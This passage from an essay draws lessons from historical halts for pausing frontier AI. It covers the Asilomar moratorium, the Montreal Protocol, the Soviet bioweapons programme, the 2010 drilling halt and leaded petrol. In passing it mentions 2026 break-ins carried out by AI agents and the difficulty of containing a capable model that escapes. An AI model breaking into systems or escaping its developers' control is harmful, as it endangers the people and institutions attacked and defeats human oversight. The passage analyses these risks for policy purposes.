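Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2009 that the withdrawal had prevented 349 deaths in England and Wales by the end of 2007, including 295 suicides. Doctors prescribed more of several other painkillers, but the researchers found no statistical evidence that deaths from those had risen. This suggests that people do not always find an equally dangerous substitute.

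In December 2023 Tesla recalled nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States, though every car stayed on the road. The road-safety regulator had concluded that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive, so Tesla added warnings and checks through a software update. The following April the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed. Owners also had to switch on part of the update themselves and could easily reverse that part.

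These measures affected products already in use because patients run out of tablets and Tesla stays connected to its cars. Downloaded model weights don't run out, and their developer has no connection to the copies, so the Tesla case is a better guide to changing a hosted model than to recalling an open-weight one.

### Gene splicing and the ozone layer

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked laboratories to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from animal viruses. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed and could not legally stop the experiments. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had complied, although no inspectors checked.

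The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, which made the scientists' agreement partly enforceable.

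In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing rivals to copy the gene for insulin broke those rules by using a piece of DNA that the institutes had not yet certified. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright also criticises the scientists for concentrating on laboratory accidents and largely leaving out military uses and wider social questions. AI developers who set their own thresholds can define the problem just as narrowly.

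Asilomar is a weak precedent for a long halt on AI. The scientists involved were a small community that relied on public grants, and they gave up a few kinds of experiment for a few months. A frontier developer would have to give up its next product while still paying for its chips.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later emphasised that they signed before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic losses.

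At first the Montreal Protocol required countries only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as the evidence and the substitutes improved, and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

Substitutes for CFCs became available partly because companies expected regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, scaled back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. A halt on AI might likewise encourage research into safer systems, but its supporters can't assume the research would succeed.

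Scientists can detect CFCs in the air wherever somebody releases them, but it still took about six years to expose one case of cheating on the ban. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

### When the halt didn't hold

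The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it, then expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

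The treaty required no routine inspections. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The outside world learned the scale of the programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might therefore have exposed the Soviet programme and shown Soviet leaders that the American one had ended.

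The American halt on deep-water drilling in 2010 faced a different problem. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig on 20 April killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt that affected 33 rigs in the Gulf of Mexico. The harm was obvious, the rigs were easy to find and the department already had legal authority.

A federal judge blocked the order on 22 June. He found that officials had not adequately explained why a fault on one rig justified stopping all the others. The department had also edited a report in a way that wrongly suggested its outside engineers supported the halt. The department issued a new order with a fuller explanation on 12 July, and on 12 October it lifted that order for companies that met new safety rules.

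The halt largely held even after the judge ruled against it, because companies expected another order and did not resume drilling. Officials later estimated that it had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, well below an early forecast of about 23,000, partly because companies kept skilled crews for the restart. A known end date probably encouraged them to do so, and it might also persuade AI developers to keep their safety staff during a halt.

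### How frontier AI compares

The ratings below apply the five conditions to each of the three tasks. They are judgements based on the evidence from 2026.

| Condition | One hosted model | Open weights | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Strong: one company controls access | Weak: anyone may hold a copy | Medium: few developers and chip factories, but in rival countries |
| Substitutes | Strong: other models remain | Medium: holders can switch but needn't | Weak: rivals want the more capable model itself |
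| Visible harm | Medium: real break-ins, some discovered late | Weak: private use leaves little trace | Weak: the gravest harms are forecasts |
| Checkable compliance | Medium: users notice lost access, but not internal use | Weak: copies are easy to hide | Medium: large sites are visible, small ones aren't |
| Authority in place | Medium: some countries have it | Weak: orders can't reach unknown holders | Weak: no treaty, and few national powers over training |

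**Producers and substitutes** make it easier to stop one model than to halt training. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers could still use its other models, much as airlines could fly other aircraft when one type was grounded. Refrigerator makers could switch to another gas because they only needed one that cooled, but AI developers want greater capability, and nothing else does the same job.

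The biggest difference between AI and the 737 MAX is **visible harm**. The aircraft's crashes killed 346 people, while nobody died in the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and Australia didn't notice the break-in it suffered. Officials can point to real AI incidents, but they must rely on forecasts to argue for halting models that don't exist yet.

**Checking compliance** was easy with aircraft because they fly in public view. SHINE's *Boeing 737 MAX makes first passenger flight in China since March 2019* gives the flight's exact take-off time, taken from a public tracking website. No such website exists for AI training runs, although the largest training sites are hard to hide.

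**Authority** matters most when time is short. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX in an afternoon because Congress had long ago given it emergency powers and it had already grounded another new Boeing in 2013. Congress also prepared for railway emergencies in 1893 when, as Perez notes, it required interstate trains to have brakes that let the driver control the whole train. The European Commission has comparable legal power over AI models on the market but has never used it, while the United States has had to improvise.

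Whether a halt holds doesn't depend only on how many of these conditions it meets. The biologists of 1974 had no legal authority and could point to no visible harm, but their halt held because it was short and demanded little. The Soviet programme shows that a state determined to cheat can defeat a ban if nobody can inspect that state. For a long halt on AI, the ability to check compliance is therefore probably the hardest condition to do without.

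### What these cases leave out

Famous halts are a biased sample, because historians and campaigners remember the successes, and halts that nobody attempted leave no record. If the record included all 6 of a field's successful halts but only 2 of its 20 failures, the success rate would appear to be 75 percent instead of 23 percent.

Leaded petrol is an often overlooked example of a halt that failed. In 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The Ethyl company, which sold the additive, suspended sales in May 1925. The following January a committee appointed by the US surgeon general found no good grounds for a ban, and sales soon resumed. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz have shown that the committee's study was too short to detect harm that builds up over years. The committee recommended further research, but for decades the industry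 paid for much of it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

Leaded petrol had one main seller, visible deaths, possible substitutes and a public authority already investigating, yet the company restarted sales after a test that could detect rapid poisoning but not slow damage. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing a model after short tests, which could miss faults that appear only in long use. The five conditions can therefore make a stop easier, but they are not enough to produce one.

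None of these technologies could improve itself. An AI model withdrawn from the public can still speed up its developer's research, whereas a grounded aircraft doesn't help Boeing design its successor. The engineered bacteria came closest because they could multiply and mutate, so biologists weakened the strains they used. AI developers have no equally dependable way to make a capable model harmless if it escapes.

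A halt on AI also becomes harder to enforce over time, which wasn't true of the grounding of the 737 MAX. During the FAA's 20-month review, the grounded aircraft stayed as they were, and no individual could build another. If AI training became three times as efficient every year, as in the earlier example of a secret project, training the same model would take only about a sixth as much compute after 20 months.
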